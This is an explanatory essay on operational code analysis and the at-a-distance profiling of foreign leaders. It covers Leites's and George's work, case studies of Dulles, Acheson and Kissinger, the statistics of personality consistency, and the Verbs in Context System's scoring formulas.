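# Operational code analysis and the profiling of foreign leaders at a distance

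## What is profiling at a distance, and when can a leader's character matter?

Profiling at a distance, also called at-a-distance assessment, means judging a person's beliefs or personality from speeches, writings and reports, without interviewing or testing them. Governments use it on foreign leaders whose next move worries them, and political psychologists also use it to study leaders, living and dead. One of the main methods, operational code analysis, dates from the years after the Second World War, when the United States government wanted help understanding how Soviet officials negotiated. The political scientist Nathan Leites tried to explain this by studying the beliefs of the Bolsheviks.

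The basic difficulty is that outsiders can count a state's missiles, ships and divisions but cannot see intentions. Three divisions on a border may mean an exercise, a bluff or an invasion, and which it is can depend on what one leader has decided or will decide next week. As Dyson and Parent (2018) point out in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, foreign leaders do not answer questions under oath about their negotiating positions or make themselves available for psychoanalytic interviews. A clinician who is unsure about a patient can ask another question or give a test, but the analyst of a foreign leader has to rely on what the leader chose to say in public and what other people say about him.

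Without some method, opinions of a leader vary widely. Dyson and Parent studied Vladimir Putin and collected senior American politicians' views of him. One saw him as a chess player among people playing marbles, and another as a reckless man who put his ego and his cronies' money ahead of his country. A government would look for a long-term plan behind each move if it believed the first, and prepare for sudden gambles if it believed the second.

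Analysts use three kinds of methods to profile leaders at a distance. The first studies beliefs, especially a leader's operational code, which is the leader's beliefs about the nature of politics and how to act effectively in it. The political scientist Alexander George organized the code into ten questions. The second measures traits and motives by counting features of a leader's word choice, such as phrases that express a wish for power. The third, psychobiography, traces a leader's conduct to upbringing and formative experiences. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post and his unit at the CIA drew heavily on it in their profiles.

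### From words to conduct

The methods that work from speech share an assumption, which Dyson and Parent state outright, that people's words are related to their thoughts and their thoughts to their actions. Almost nobody would deny this, but the usefulness of a profile depends on how strong each relation is, because the weaknesses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader's words correlate with his beliefs at 0.6 and his beliefs with his actions at 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If his words are related to his actions only through his beliefs, the correlation between words and actions is the product of the two, 0.3.

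A life history relies less on public speech, but it assumes that early experience explains what an adult leader thinks and does. George, who did more than anyone to make the study of beliefs systematic, warned that the explanation of any decision is complicated and that beliefs are only one set of causes in it.

Forecasting also depends on how far the leader's actions determine what his state does. A cabinet, a general staff, a budget and perhaps an electorate can constrain a head of government. If he cannot change his country's policy, even a flawless profile of him is no use for forecasting it.

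### When one person can change what a state does

The standard treatment of this last link is Fred Greenstein's *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967). Greenstein, an American political scientist, noticed that people who dismissed personality as a cause were confusing two objections. The first, which he called action dispensability, is that events would have taken the same course even if the person had acted differently. The second, actor dispensability, is that anyone else in the same post would have done the same thing. A profile helps a forecaster only if both objections are false. Suppose a president signs a mobilisation order that starts a war. His signature mattered, but if every plausible holder of the office would have signed, his character does not explain the decision, and an analyst would have done as well to study the office.

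In response to the first objection, Greenstein gave three conditions that make a person's acts more likely to change the outcome. The first is an environment that can be restructured, meaning that it is so precariously balanced that a modest push can have a large result. The second is a strong position in that environment, which a dictator has and a junior legislator does not. The third is skill, which can partly make up for the other two, since an abler politician has less need of a favourable post or a pliable situation. Greenstein's example of the first condition was the Europe of the 1930s, as described in Alan Bullock's biography of Hitler. He recognized, however, that an analyst cannot show that an environment was open to restructuring by pointing out that one man restructured it. The analyst needs some sign of instability that could have been seen beforehand.

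Whether different leaders would act differently depends on how much the situation constrains them. Greenstein argued that personal differences affect behavior when a situation is ambiguous, because it is new, complicated or full of contradictory signals, and when departing from the expected course carries little penalty. An unprecedented crisis meets these conditions, but a routine United Nations vote on which the foreign ministry has held the same position for twenty years does not.

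An analyst can use these conditions to identify when a leader's character can matter, but not to measure how much leaders actually matter. That is hard to measure because leaders do not come and go at random. Voters throw out governments in recessions, and coups are rarer when growth is high. So if a country's fortunes change under a new leader, the cause may be whatever removed the old one.

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this by studying only leaders who died in office of illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on economic growth. Their data covered 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 assassinations, since the same unrest can cause both an assassination and a slump. They also dropped deaths with too little economic data or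 too close in time to another leader's death, which left 57.

For each death, Jones and Olken compared average yearly growth in the five years before with average yearly growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies from year to year anyway, so they squared each change, divided it by the variance that ordinary fluctuation in that country would produce, and averaged the results over all 57 deaths. If leaders made no difference, the average should be close to 1, but it was 1.312, or 31 per cent more variance than normal. From that excess they estimated that one standard deviation of "leader quality" corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which would leave an economy about 16 per cent larger after a decade. As a check, they repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, and the effect disappeared, as it should.

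The results differed sharply between autocracies and democracies. Among autocrats the figure was 1.621, equivalent to 2.1 percentage points of growth a year. In democracies a leader's death had no detectable effect, although with only 22 such deaths a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in regimes without political parties and absent in regimes with them. China grew at 1.7 per cent a year under Mao, counting from the start of the data, and at 5.9 per cent after him. Mozambique's annual growth rose from minus 7.7 per cent under Samora Machel to plus 2.4 per cent after him. These results fit Greenstein's condition about a person's position well.

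This finding gives profilers only limited support. Growth was as likely to rise as to fall after the 57 deaths, and the average change was a tenth of a percentage point, practically zero. Neither the leader's age nor his years in office predicted the direction of the change. Jones and Olken showed that it matters who is in charge, but they could not say in advance what difference a leader would make, which profilers promise to predict. "Leader quality" in their model also covers anything that changes when the leader does, including his competence, faction and choice of finance minister as well as his character.

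Profilers mostly want to know about war, and the study provides little evidence about it. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in either external conflicts or civil wars after a leader's death, but they added that such conflicts are rare enough for their sample to have missed a real effect. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that leaders decide between war and peace, and it counts only weakly against it.

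### One decision and a run of decisions

When an autocrat with no party to restrain him faces a crisis nobody has seen before, his character can affect what he does. Whether his character is stable enough to forecast from is a separate question.

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*, which started two decades of argument among psychologists over that question. They had assumed that a conscientious person would be more conscientious than his neighbours nearly everywhere, but when they observed people, they mostly did not find this. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) retells the case of Theodore Newcomb, who in the 1920s kept daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp to find out whether the outgoing boys were outgoing throughout. He noted such things as how much of the time a boy talked at table. The average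 correlation from one situation to another was about 0.14, which shocked Newcomb so much that he eventually changed fields. Squared, it means that differences among the boys in one situation accounted for only about 2 per cent of the differences in another.

Mischel also coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers repeatedly found when they compared questionnaire scores with anything other than another questionnaire. A person's behavior on a given occasion seemed to depend a great deal on the situation.

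Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that his colleagues had been wrong to try to predict single acts. A single act is a poor measure of a person because it also depends on mood, tiredness, luck and who else is in the room. If you average a person's acts over many occasions, these influences tend to cancel, while whatever is constant in the person remains. Epstein showed for several kinds of response that reliability rises with the number of occasions. On this view, calling a man aggressive means that over time he does aggressive things more often than other people do, not that he will do one on a particular day.

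The arithmetic is an old formula from mental testing that bears the names of Spearman and Brown. If single acts correlate with one another at r, then an average over k acts has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between that average and the average of k other acts of the same kind. If r = 0.15, about what Newcomb found, and k = 20, the numerator is 20 × 0.15 = 3 and the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.15 = 3.85, so the reliability is about 0.78. Many psychologists would be content to use a measurement this reliable, even though the individual acts looked nearly unrelated.

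So Epstein was right, and a leader's general tendency may be quite knowable. But a government in a crisis usually wants to predict a single act, such as whether the leader will cross a border. The same assumptions also let us calculate how well an average over past acts predicts one further act. The correlation between them is the square root of the product of the average's reliability and r.

| Past acts averaged | Correlation with another average of the same size | Correlation with one further act |
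|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The middle column rises to 1, but the last column levels off at 0.39, the square root of 0.15. More evidence about the leader cannot raise it further, because the remaining variation depends on the occasion. To do better, an analyst has to study the occasion itself, including the advice the leader is getting, the state of his army, and what he thinks the other side will do.

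A correlation of 0.39 is stronger than it looks. In *Persons, behaviors and situations*, a survey of the field written after the quarrel had died down, Funder (2009) notes that psychologists later raised the supposed limit on such correlations from 0.30 to 0.40, and that some of the most famous demonstrations of the power of situations found effects no larger than that. With correlations of this size, yes-or-no predictions are right 65 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss, which is a useful improvement for an intelligence service.

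The 65 to 70 per cent figure depends on yes and no being about equally common, which is not true of the decisions that governments fear. If leaders in comparable crises attack one time in twenty, an analyst who ignores the leader and always predicts peace will be right 95 per cent of the time. That one in twenty is the base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs among comparable cases. A profile is worth having only if it leads to better predictions than the base rate alone.

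The table's value of r = 0.15 is in line with studies of boys at camp, but heads of government may be more or less consistent than the boys. At r = 0.30, the ceiling would be 0.55. The formula also treats the chance influences on each act as independent. Twenty decisions that a leader makes in one month, with the same advisers and the same faulty intelligence, therefore provide much less information than twenty independent observations.

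Mischel agreed that averaging brings out real differences between people, but objected that it discards equally real differences in how they behave from one situation to the next. His example is two men with the same overall score for aggression. One bullies those beneath him and is charming to those above, while the other does the reverse. Anybody who has to deal with either man needs to know which is which. When he and his colleagues went back to a summer camp, this time with video cameras, they again found that a child's aggression in one type of situation was a poor guide to his aggression in another. Mischel's earlier work with college students had shown that people's behaviour was fairly stable over time within a single type of situation. On this account, character is a set of if-then patterns, and the forecaster should ask what a leader does when somebody weaker provokes him.

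Funder is more sceptical. In one analysis that he cites, people's general dispositions had a stability of around 0.80, but their if-then patterns only about 0.30. These patterns are what is left after the general tendency is subtracted, so they are noisy. Establishing them also takes many observations. Researchers at a camp can see the same child teased dozens of times in a summer, whereas a head of state may face the choice of whether to invade a neighbour once in his career.

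## What did Leites and George mean by an operational code?

Nathan Leites hoped to learn from leaders' writings what a short record of decisions could not show. A leader who has faced a certain kind of crisis only once may still have written for decades about when to attack, when to retreat and whether to trust an enemy. Leites was born in St Petersburg in 1912, took a doctorate at Freiburg, emigrated to the United States and in 1949 joined the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. RAND issued his hundred-page report on the Soviet leadership in August 1950, and McGraw-Hill published it as a book the next year.

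In *The Operational Code of the Politburo*, Leites (1951) set out the rules that Bolsheviks believed a person had to follow to be effective in politics. The Politburo was the small committee that ran the Communist Party and, through it, the Soviet Union. Leites looked for practical maxims in the writings of Lenin and Stalin rather than for the large theories of Leninism. Much of this writing was meant to instruct party members, so there is reason to take it more seriously than a speech to foreigners. But Lenin had died in 1924, and Leites had to assume that the party had trained its living leaders to think as Lenin did.

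Lenin summed up the most basic rule as *kto kogo* ("who whom"), meaning who will defeat whom. In this view of politics, the party must destroy its enemy or be destroyed. An analyst who thought the Politburo believed this would expect Soviet negotiators to treat a Western gesture of goodwill as a trick or a sign of weakness. The analyst would also expect any treaty to reflect the balance of strength when it was signed and to last only about as long as that balance did, without ending the contest.

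Other rules concern pressure. The party should push until it meets serious resistance, and keep pressing an enemy who gives way. An analyst would therefore expect an early Western concession to bring a new demand instead of a matching concession. The party should also resist small demands from the start, because yielding to one invites the next. This would lead to long haggling over minor matters such as the order of an agenda. Violent language is useful too, because it can make a strong opponent overestimate the party's strength and determination, and a serious opponent will not go to war over an insult. Abuse across the table therefore did not mean that the talks were about to collapse.

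A good Bolshevik also had to know when to stop. The party condemned "adventures", meaning gambles that endangered what it already held, and saw no shame in retreating before a stronger enemy. In 1918 Lenin gave up an enormous amount of territory to Germany in the treaty of Brest-Litovsk to save the revolution. If a Western government held firm, the Soviet side might drop a demand abruptly, without needing a compromise to save face.

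Together, the rules about pushing and the rules about stopping fit so many actions that they are hard to use for forecasting. In June 1948 Stalin closed the land routes to West Berlin, and in May 1949, after the Western airlift had succeeded, he reopened them. His actions fit the rule to push and then the rule to stop in time. If the blockade had lasted another year, an analyst could have said that Stalin had not yet met serious resistance. To forecast when it would end, the analyst would have needed to know how much resistance the Politburo would consider serious, which Lenin's writings don't specify. Still, the rules do imply that the Politburo would not fight a hopeless war for honor or make a large concession just to earn trust.

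Leites knew he still had to show that the rules were useful. In *The Politburo Through Western Eyes*, Leites (1952) granted that research on ruling elites had yet to demonstrate any "operational utility", and compared past statements about Soviet policy in *The Economist* with his own current estimates. He said that the statements he quoted were not representative, and that the most useful were often those that differed both from what had happened and from what he now thought. *The Economist* made its statements before the events, whereas Leites wrote after them and chose which statements to discuss, so the comparison does not test who was the better forecaster. Fitting an explanation to something that has already happened, known as retrodiction, is much easier than forecasting.

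### The Bolshevik character

In *A Study of Bolshevism* (1953), Leites added an account of why Bolsheviks held such beliefs. He compared their writings with nineteenth-century Russian literature, which he used as evidence of what the old intelligentsia had been like. He saw its members as people who talked endlessly, gave in to moods and brooded on death. The Bolshevik made himself into the opposite, a hard, controlled man who was always working. Lenin used Oblomov, the hero of Ivan Goncharov's novel who can hardly get off his couch, as a name for everything he wanted to drive out of Russian life.

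Leites explained this reversal as what Freud called a reaction formation, a defense in which a person adopts the opposite of a wish he cannot admit to having. Leites thought that the Bolsheviks' hardness defended them against a fear of death and against passive, partly homosexual wishes. If he was right, their belief that the enemy is always about to annihilate the party came partly from within themselves, and a friendly American policy would do little to weaken it.

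That is a serious claim about policy, and the evidence for it is poor. Nobody had psychoanalyzed Lenin or Stalin, and a novel can show what educated Russians worried about but not what Stalin unconsciously wished for. The theory is also hard to disprove, because softness counts as evidence of the wish and hardness counts as evidence of the defense against it. A simpler explanation for the Politburo's belief that losers in politics die is that its members had lived through prison, exile, civil war, foreign intervention and Stalin's purges.

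Reviewers took the book seriously but disagreed about what it had achieved. The sociologist Daniel Bell included Leites's theory in his 1958 survey of ten rival approaches to predicting Soviet behavior. Readers had reason to be wary of psychoanalytic explanations of Russians, since the anthropologist Geoffrey Gorer had been ridiculed a few years earlier for suggesting that swaddling infants tightly had helped form the Russian character.

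Albert Glotzer, an American who had worked for Trotsky during his exile, attacked Leites from the left in 1955. In a review reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, he complained that Leites treated Stalinist politics as if it had no roots except a long tradition, and ignored the class nature of the Soviet state. Glotzer held that the state belonged to a new ruling class of bureaucrats who collectively owned its property. His objection has force even for readers who reject that theory. It applies Greenstein's idea of actor dispensability to a whole party, since if a ruling group acts as it does because of its position, another group in the same position will act much the same way, whatever its members have read.

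### George's ten questions

Alexander George thought that political scientists had neglected something valuable in this work. In *The "Operational Code"*, a RAND memorandum that he published in revised form in *International Studies Quarterly* in 1969, George (1967) separated the beliefs about strategy from the psychoanalysis. He did so for practical reasons. He had no general objection to psychoanalytic ideas, and had used them in a 1956 biography of Woodrow Wilson that he wrote with his wife, Juliette George. But while a historian can learn from Lenin's writings whether he believed in pursuing a retreating enemy, the historian would have to psychoanalyze Lenin to learn whether that belief was a defense against the fear of death. A belief can also affect a decision even if no one knows where it came from. George left it to later researchers to connect beliefs with personality if they could.

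George also changed what an operational code was. Leites had described the doctrine of one party, but George restated the issues that had occupied the old Bolsheviks as general questions, arguing that every political leader has to form some view on them. Five are philosophical questions about what the political world is like, and five are instrumental questions about how to act in it. The right-hand column gives the Bolshevik answers in brief.

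| | George's question | The Bolshevik answer |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 | Is political life basically harmony or conflict, and what are one's opponents like? | A fight to the finish against an enemy who means to destroy the party |
| P-2 | What are the prospects of achieving one's deepest political aims, and in what respects should one be optimistic or pessimistic? | Victory should come, but a blunder could still bring catastrophe |
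| P-3 | Is the political future predictable, in what sense and how far? | The general direction is, the route is not |
| P-4 | How much control can one have over history, and what is one's own part in moving it? | History supplies openings, and the party has to use them |
| P-5 | What part does chance play in human affairs? | Very little, since few events are accidents |
| I-1 | How should one choose goals for action? | Aim for the most the situation might yield, with lesser goals in reserve |
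| I-2 | How does one pursue goals most effectively? | Push hard, pursue an enemy in retreat, stop in time |
| I-3 | How should one calculate, control and accept risks? | Keep the ambitious goal and limit the means, so as to be able to break off |
| I-4 | What is the best timing for action? | Strike when the moment comes, and wait or retreat until then |
| I-5 | How useful are different means, and what is each one for? | Choose force, threats, insults or concessions by their effect |

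The Bolshevik answer about risk shows why such a scheme might help an analyst. A Western official may judge the danger of a move by the size of its goal, and so see an attempt to force three powers out of Berlin as reckless. Stalin blocked roads and railways but did not shoot down the airlift's planes, and he could reopen the roads whenever he liked. If he thought that limiting the means used keeps risk under control, he may have seen the blockade as fairly cautious.

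George admitted that "operational code" was a misleading name, because it suggests a book of recipes that a leader applies mechanically. He compared a leader's beliefs to a prism through which the leader sees events. They affect how he diagnoses a situation, including what he thinks the other side is up to, and then which responses seem sensible, foolish or not worth considering. In a 1979 essay, George called these two effects diagnostic propensities and choice propensities. He counted beliefs as only one cause among several, since a leader who strongly tends to suspect his enemies may still sign a treaty with them if his treasury is empty or his allies insist.

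Leaders also probably don't all have a code to the same degree. *Operational Codes in Foreign Policy*, a later historical essay on this research, notes that some leaders seem to keep to a code more strictly than others, which makes it hard to determine what belongs in one. The essay calls the codes of individual decision-makers "micro-codes" and distinguishes them from party ideologies and wider political cultures. In these terms, Leites had mostly described a party ideology. That made his task easier in one way, because a disciplined party writes down its doctrine and teaches it. A politician who has never had to state his view of the role of chance in history may not have a settled one, and an analyst trying to answer all ten of George's questions will be tempted to supply one for him.

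Even a written doctrine can change. In February 1956, three years after Stalin's death, Nikita Khrushchev told the Twentieth Party Congress that war with the capitalist countries was no longer inevitable. This revised an important part of the answer to P-1, though the Soviet Union remained unfriendly. An analyst who read only Lenin and Stalin would have missed the change.

### Dulles, Acheson and Kissinger

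Ole Holsti's study of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, came out before George's memorandum. Holsti (1962), in *The Belief System and National Images*, collected 434 documents containing Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress. He extracted 3,584 assertions that judged the Soviet Union and scored each for direction and strength on one of four scales, which covered how hostile Soviet policy was, how strong the country was, how successful its policies were, and how good or bad it was overall.

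Dulles thought the Soviet Union more hostile at some times than at others during his years in office, but Holsti found almost no connection between these changes and his overall judgment of the country. If Dulles had been open to good news, one would expect that judgment to improve when he saw less hostility. But at those times he also tended to see less Soviet strength and success, so it appeared to him that the Soviets were behaving better only because they were failing.

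In 1956 Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. A year earlier, the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw its troops from Austria. Dulles had treated this step as a test of Soviet good faith, but he then explained it as a result of the failure of Soviet policy in Europe. Holsti called this pattern the "inherent bad faith" model, a phrase he took from Henry Kissinger. A person who holds it reads a hostile act as proof of hostility and a friendly act as proof of weakness or cunning, so nothing the enemy does can change his mind.

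A closed belief can still be true. Khrushchev wanted to save money and manpower and meant to rely more on nuclear weapons, so Dulles's explanation was at least partly right. But his belief appears closed because his overall judgment hardly changed over six years, whatever Moscow did. An analyst in Moscow could have used that pattern to warn his government that small concessions would not soften Dulles and might encourage him to press harder.

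Dulles's approach was awkwardly similar to Leites's. Dulles studied Stalin's *Problems of Leninism* closely and told audiences that it was as good a guide to Soviet intentions as *Mein Kampf* had been to Hitler's. He was, in effect, doing operational code analysis himself. If the Bolsheviks did believe that a weak party should retreat in order to attack later, then a Soviet concession was a tactical retreat. An analyst who accepted all of Leites's rules would therefore end up with the bad faith model that Holsti found in Dulles. Like Dulles, he could never discover that the rules were out of date unless he decided in advance which Politburo actions they could not explain.

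Holsti answered George's ten questions for Dulles in 1970, and David McLellan did the same for Dean Acheson, Dulles's predecessor, in 1971. In McLellan's account, Acheson also thought conflict was a normal part of politics, but he distrusted moral crusades and did not expect final victories. He believed a statesman's job was to manage problems, since he could seldom solve them. Acheson thought it pointless to negotiate with the Soviet Union from weakness and wanted the West to build what he called "situations of strength" first. Much of what he did fits this view. When Stalin proposed a reunified, neutral Germany in March 1952, Acheson kept binding West Germany to the Western alliance and made no serious attempt to explore the offer.

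But Acheson had helped to decide these policies long before McLellan worked out his code, and he had defended them at length in books he wrote after leaving office. A man's account of his principles, written when he knows how things turned out, will naturally agree with his conduct. The comparison with Dulles raises a further difficulty. Dulles saw a moral struggle with atheistic communism where Acheson saw a problem of power, and he spoke of liberating Eastern Europe. Yet he and Eisenhower did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian rising in 1956, and for the most part they kept to the policy of containment they had inherited from Acheson. The two secretaries had rather different codes but followed much the same policy, as one would expect if alliances and nuclear weapons left either man little choice.

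Stephen Walker's 1977 study of Kissinger has a better design because the texts came before the conduct. Kissinger had written several books on diplomacy and strategy as a professor at Harvard before he became Richard Nixon's national security adviser in January 1969. Walker derived an operational code from these academic writings and compared it with American conduct in the negotiations to end the Vietnam War, from 1969 to 1973. According to this code, a statesman should seek limited aims and answer an opponent's escalation with force, while offering moderate terms so that the opponent has a reason to settle.

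Walker found that the conduct was broadly consistent with the beliefs. The events of May 1972 illustrate this. After a large North Vietnamese offensive, Nixon announced that the United States would mine North Vietnam's harbors. In the same speech, he offered to withdraw all American forces within four months of a ceasefire and the return of prisoners. These terms were easier than any Washington had publicly offered before.

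Kissinger had even published something close to a plan in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1969, proposing that Washington and Hanoi settle the military questions while the South Vietnamese parties settled the political ones. The Paris agreement of January 1973 largely followed that division. The article also called for North Vietnamese troops to leave the South when the Americans did, but the United States gave up that demand in 1971. A reader of the article would therefore have forecast the shape of the agreement fairly well but missed the concession that mattered most to South Vietnam.

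Even so, the study doesn't show that Kissinger's beliefs caused the policy. Nixon made the decisions and had his own reasons for mixing threats with offers. Many governments that want to leave a war without appearing to lose it do something similar. Walker also knew how the negotiations had ended when he read the books, and it is hard to read with that knowledge and not notice the passages that fit. A real test would have required someone who did not know the outcome to extract the code and write down what it implied.

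### Sorting the codes into types

By the mid-1970s researchers had written a number of portraits of leaders' operational codes, each in its own terms, which made them hard to compare. Holsti (1977) proposed a typology in a report to the National Science Foundation. He thought that a leader's beliefs about the nature and source of conflict would largely determine the leader's answers to the other operational code questions. A leader who thinks conflict is temporary can hope to remove its cause, while one who thinks it is permanent can only manage it. Combining these two views with three possible sources of conflict gives six types.

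| Where conflict comes from | Conflict is temporary | Conflict is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Human beings | A: misunderstanding causes wars, so talk and reassure | D: human nature does not change |
| Particular kinds of state | B: aggressive states cause wars, so do not appease them | E: nations will always produce conflict |
| The international system | C: the lack of order among states causes wars, so build institutions | F: states will always have to look after themselves |

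Walker later merged types D, E and F, because leaders who think conflict is permanent tend to draw similar conclusions about how to act, whatever they think causes it. If a rival makes an ambiguous move, a forecaster can use the typology to predict that a type A leader will want to talk and a type B leader will want to show resolve. The typology also predicts that a leader's ten answers will be consistent with one another, which researchers can check. Real leaders often combine types, and the analyst then has to decide which answers to give more weight.

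Crawford (1985), an army major, sorted some of the same men quite differently in *Decision-Making in National Security Affairs*, a master's thesis at the US Army Command and General Staff College. He spread the ten beliefs over 24 dimensions and divided each dimension into three ranges, one for each of three theories of decision-making. Roughly, an analytic decision-maker weighs alternatives, a cognitive one fits new information to what he already believes, and a cybernetic one watches a few signals and responds by routine. He classed Acheson as analytic, Dulles as cognitive, and James Byrnes, secretary of state from 1945 to 1947, as cybernetic.

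This is limited confirmation because Crawford looked for men he could reasonably expect to fit each of the three models. Operational code studies existed for only a handful of leaders, not including Byrnes, so Crawford inferred Byrnes's beliefs from a psychobiography. He checked the result against the historical record only for Byrnes. He described the work as preliminary, and he reduced the 24 dimensions to six using his own judgment about which beliefs were central.

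### When two readers disagree

All of these portraits depend on somebody reading a large body of text and deciding what the author believes. Readers can disagree widely, as they have about Kissinger's early writings. Many took *A World Restored*, his book on the diplomacy that followed the Napoleonic Wars, as the work of a realist who admired the Austrian statesman Metternich and cared mainly about the balance of power. Niall Ferguson found the book critical of Metternich, and he subtitled his 2015 biography of Kissinger *The Idealist*. He portrayed Kissinger as a follower of Kant who thought that free moral choice shapes history more than material forces do. The two readings would lead to different answers to P-4, on how much control a person has over events, and perhaps to P-1 as well.

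Sometimes the disagreement comes from the choice of texts. In *War, Peace and Change* (1939) Dulles blamed war on a rigid system of sovereign states that had no peaceful way to adjust to change. In the 1950s he blamed the Soviet Communists. He looks like Holsti's type C in the book and type B in the later speeches. He may have changed his mind, in which case the later texts are the better guide to what he would do in office. Or he may have kept the older belief and said less about it once he was secretary of state.

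Small disagreements between readers add up quickly. Suppose that two careful readers agree on each of George's ten questions 80 per cent of the time, and that agreeing on one question does not make them more likely to agree on the next. They will give the same ten answers only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). Holsti's typology needs only two judgments, so at the same rate of agreement they would place a leader in the same type about 64 per cent of the time. For more than a third of leaders, a government's expectations might therefore depend on which analyst it had hired.

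The 80 per cent agreement overstates how reliable the coding is, because readers who guessed would also agree sometimes. If a question has three equally likely answers, guesses match a third of the time. The usual correction subtracts that third from the observed agreement and divides the result by the remaining two thirds, which gives (0.80 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.70. Most of the early case studies have no such figure, because each had one author who chose the texts, read them and wrote up the code.

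Researchers can reduce the problem by writing coding instructions before they read, having two people code the same texts separately, and not telling either coder what the leader later did. Holsti's project in the 1970s drew up detailed instructions of this sort. Later researchers scored beliefs by counting verbs, so that two people who apply the same rules to the same speech should get nearly the same numbers. Somebody still has to check that the numbers measure the beliefs they are supposed to measure. *Operational Codes in Foreign Policy* concludes that the best check on the quantitative results is qualitative analysis, which again depends on the reader's judgment.

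## How does the Verbs in Context System turn speeches into belief scores?

Stephen Walker worked out Kissinger's operational code by reading Kissinger's books. Two decades later, Walker, Schafer and Young (1998), in *Systematic Procedures for Operational Code Analysis*, replaced most of that reading with counting verbs. Their Verbs in Context System (VICS) uses the verbs in a leader's speeches to score the leader on George's ten questions. The reasoning is that a president who mostly describes other countries as attacking, threatening and obstructing probably thinks the political world is hostile, even if he never says so.

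Researchers tested the system on Jimmy Carter. During his first three years as president, his view of the political world and his approach to action were much the same from one issue to another. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, his support for human rights held steady, but his scores for how he viewed the Soviet Union and others in the political world, and for how he approached Moscow, shifted by more than chance would explain. It is encouraging that the scores moved when they should have, but the change was already clear without the system, because Carter told a television interviewer within days of the invasion that his opinion of the Soviets had changed drastically.

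### Scoring a verb

The coder, a person or a program, looks for transitive verbs, which take an object, as "bombed" does in "they bombed the port". For each verb, the coder decides whether the subject is "self" (the speaker or the speaker's own government or country) or "other" (everybody else). The coder then decides whether the act is friendly or hostile, and whether it is a deed or only words. Words are either promises and threats or statements of support and opposition, so there are six categories in all. On the scale from hostile to friendly, deeds are further from zero than words because they have larger consequences.

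The last two columns of this table are the counts for an imaginary leader whose speech contains 50 codable verbs.

| Value | Category | Example | Self | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Reward (deed) | We sent them grain | 2 | 2 |
| +2 | Promise (word) | We will send them grain | 1 | 2 |
| +1 | Appeal or support (word) | We support their application | 10 | 11 |
| −1 | Oppose or resist (word) | We reject their claim | 3 | 7 |
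| −2 | Threaten (word) | We will bomb their ports | 1 | 2 |
| −3 | Punish (deed) | We bombed their ports | 3 | 6 |
| | Total | | 20 | 30 |

Dyson and Parent give an example from a book of interviews with Putin published in 2000: "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." The subject is "we", so the coder marks it as self. Using force is a hostile deed, so it counts as a punishment and scores −3. The coder also notes the target and files the sentence under terrorism and Chechnya. The target doesn't enter the formulas, but analysts can use the topics to calculate separate scores for each one.

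The scale is fairly crude. Expelling a diplomat and destroying a city both score −3, and a reward counts as exactly three times as friendly as a word of support. Walker and his co-authors chose the distances between scores rather than measuring them.

### From counts to scores

Most of the formulas use shares, averages or ratios of the counts. P-3 and I-3 also need the index of qualitative variation (IQV), a standard measure of how evenly items are spread over a set of categories:

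IQV = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σp²)

Here k is the number of categories (six) and p is the share of verbs in each category. The sum runs over all six. The IQV is 0 if every verb falls in one category and 1 if the verbs are spread evenly.

| Index | What it is meant to measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 | How friendly the political world is (−1 to +1) | Friendly share of others' verbs minus hostile share | 0.00 |
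| P-2 | Optimism about achieving one's aims (−1 to +1) | Average value of others' verbs, divided by 3 | −0.09 |
| P-3 | How predictable the future is (0 to 1) | 1 − IQV of others' verbs | 0.09 |
| P-4 | One's own control over events (0 to 1) | Self verbs divided by all verbs | 0.40 |
| P-5 | The role of chance (0 to 1) | 1 − (P-3 × P-4) | 0.96 |
| I-1 | Preference for a cooperative strategy (−1 to +1) | Friendly share of self verbs minus hostile share | 0.30 |
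| I-2 | How cooperative one's tactics are, allowing for intensity (−1 to +1) | Average value of self verbs, divided by 3 | 0.07 |
| I-3 | Acceptance of risk (0 to 1) | 1 − IQV of self verbs | 0.17 |
| I-4a | Readiness to switch between cooperation and conflict (0 to 1) | 1 − the difference between the friendly and hostile shares of self verbs, ignoring its sign | 0.70 |
| I-4b | Readiness to switch between words and deeds (0 to 1) | 1 − the difference between the word and deed shares of self verbs, ignoring its sign | 0.50 |

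I-5, on the usefulness of different means, is the share of self verbs in each of the six categories. This leader's shares are 0.10 for reward, 0.05 for promise, 0.50 for support, 0.15 for oppose, 0.05 for threaten and 0.15 for punish.

Thirteen of the leader's own 20 verbs are friendly and seven are hostile, so his I-1 is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. He seems to prefer cooperation, but his I-2 is much closer to zero. The friendly verbs add up to 6 + 2 + 10 = 18 points and the hostile ones to 3 + 2 + 9 = 14. Dividing the 4-point difference by 20 verbs and then by 3 gives 0.07. His I-2 is lower because most of his friendly verbs only express support, while three of the seven hostile ones are actual punishments.

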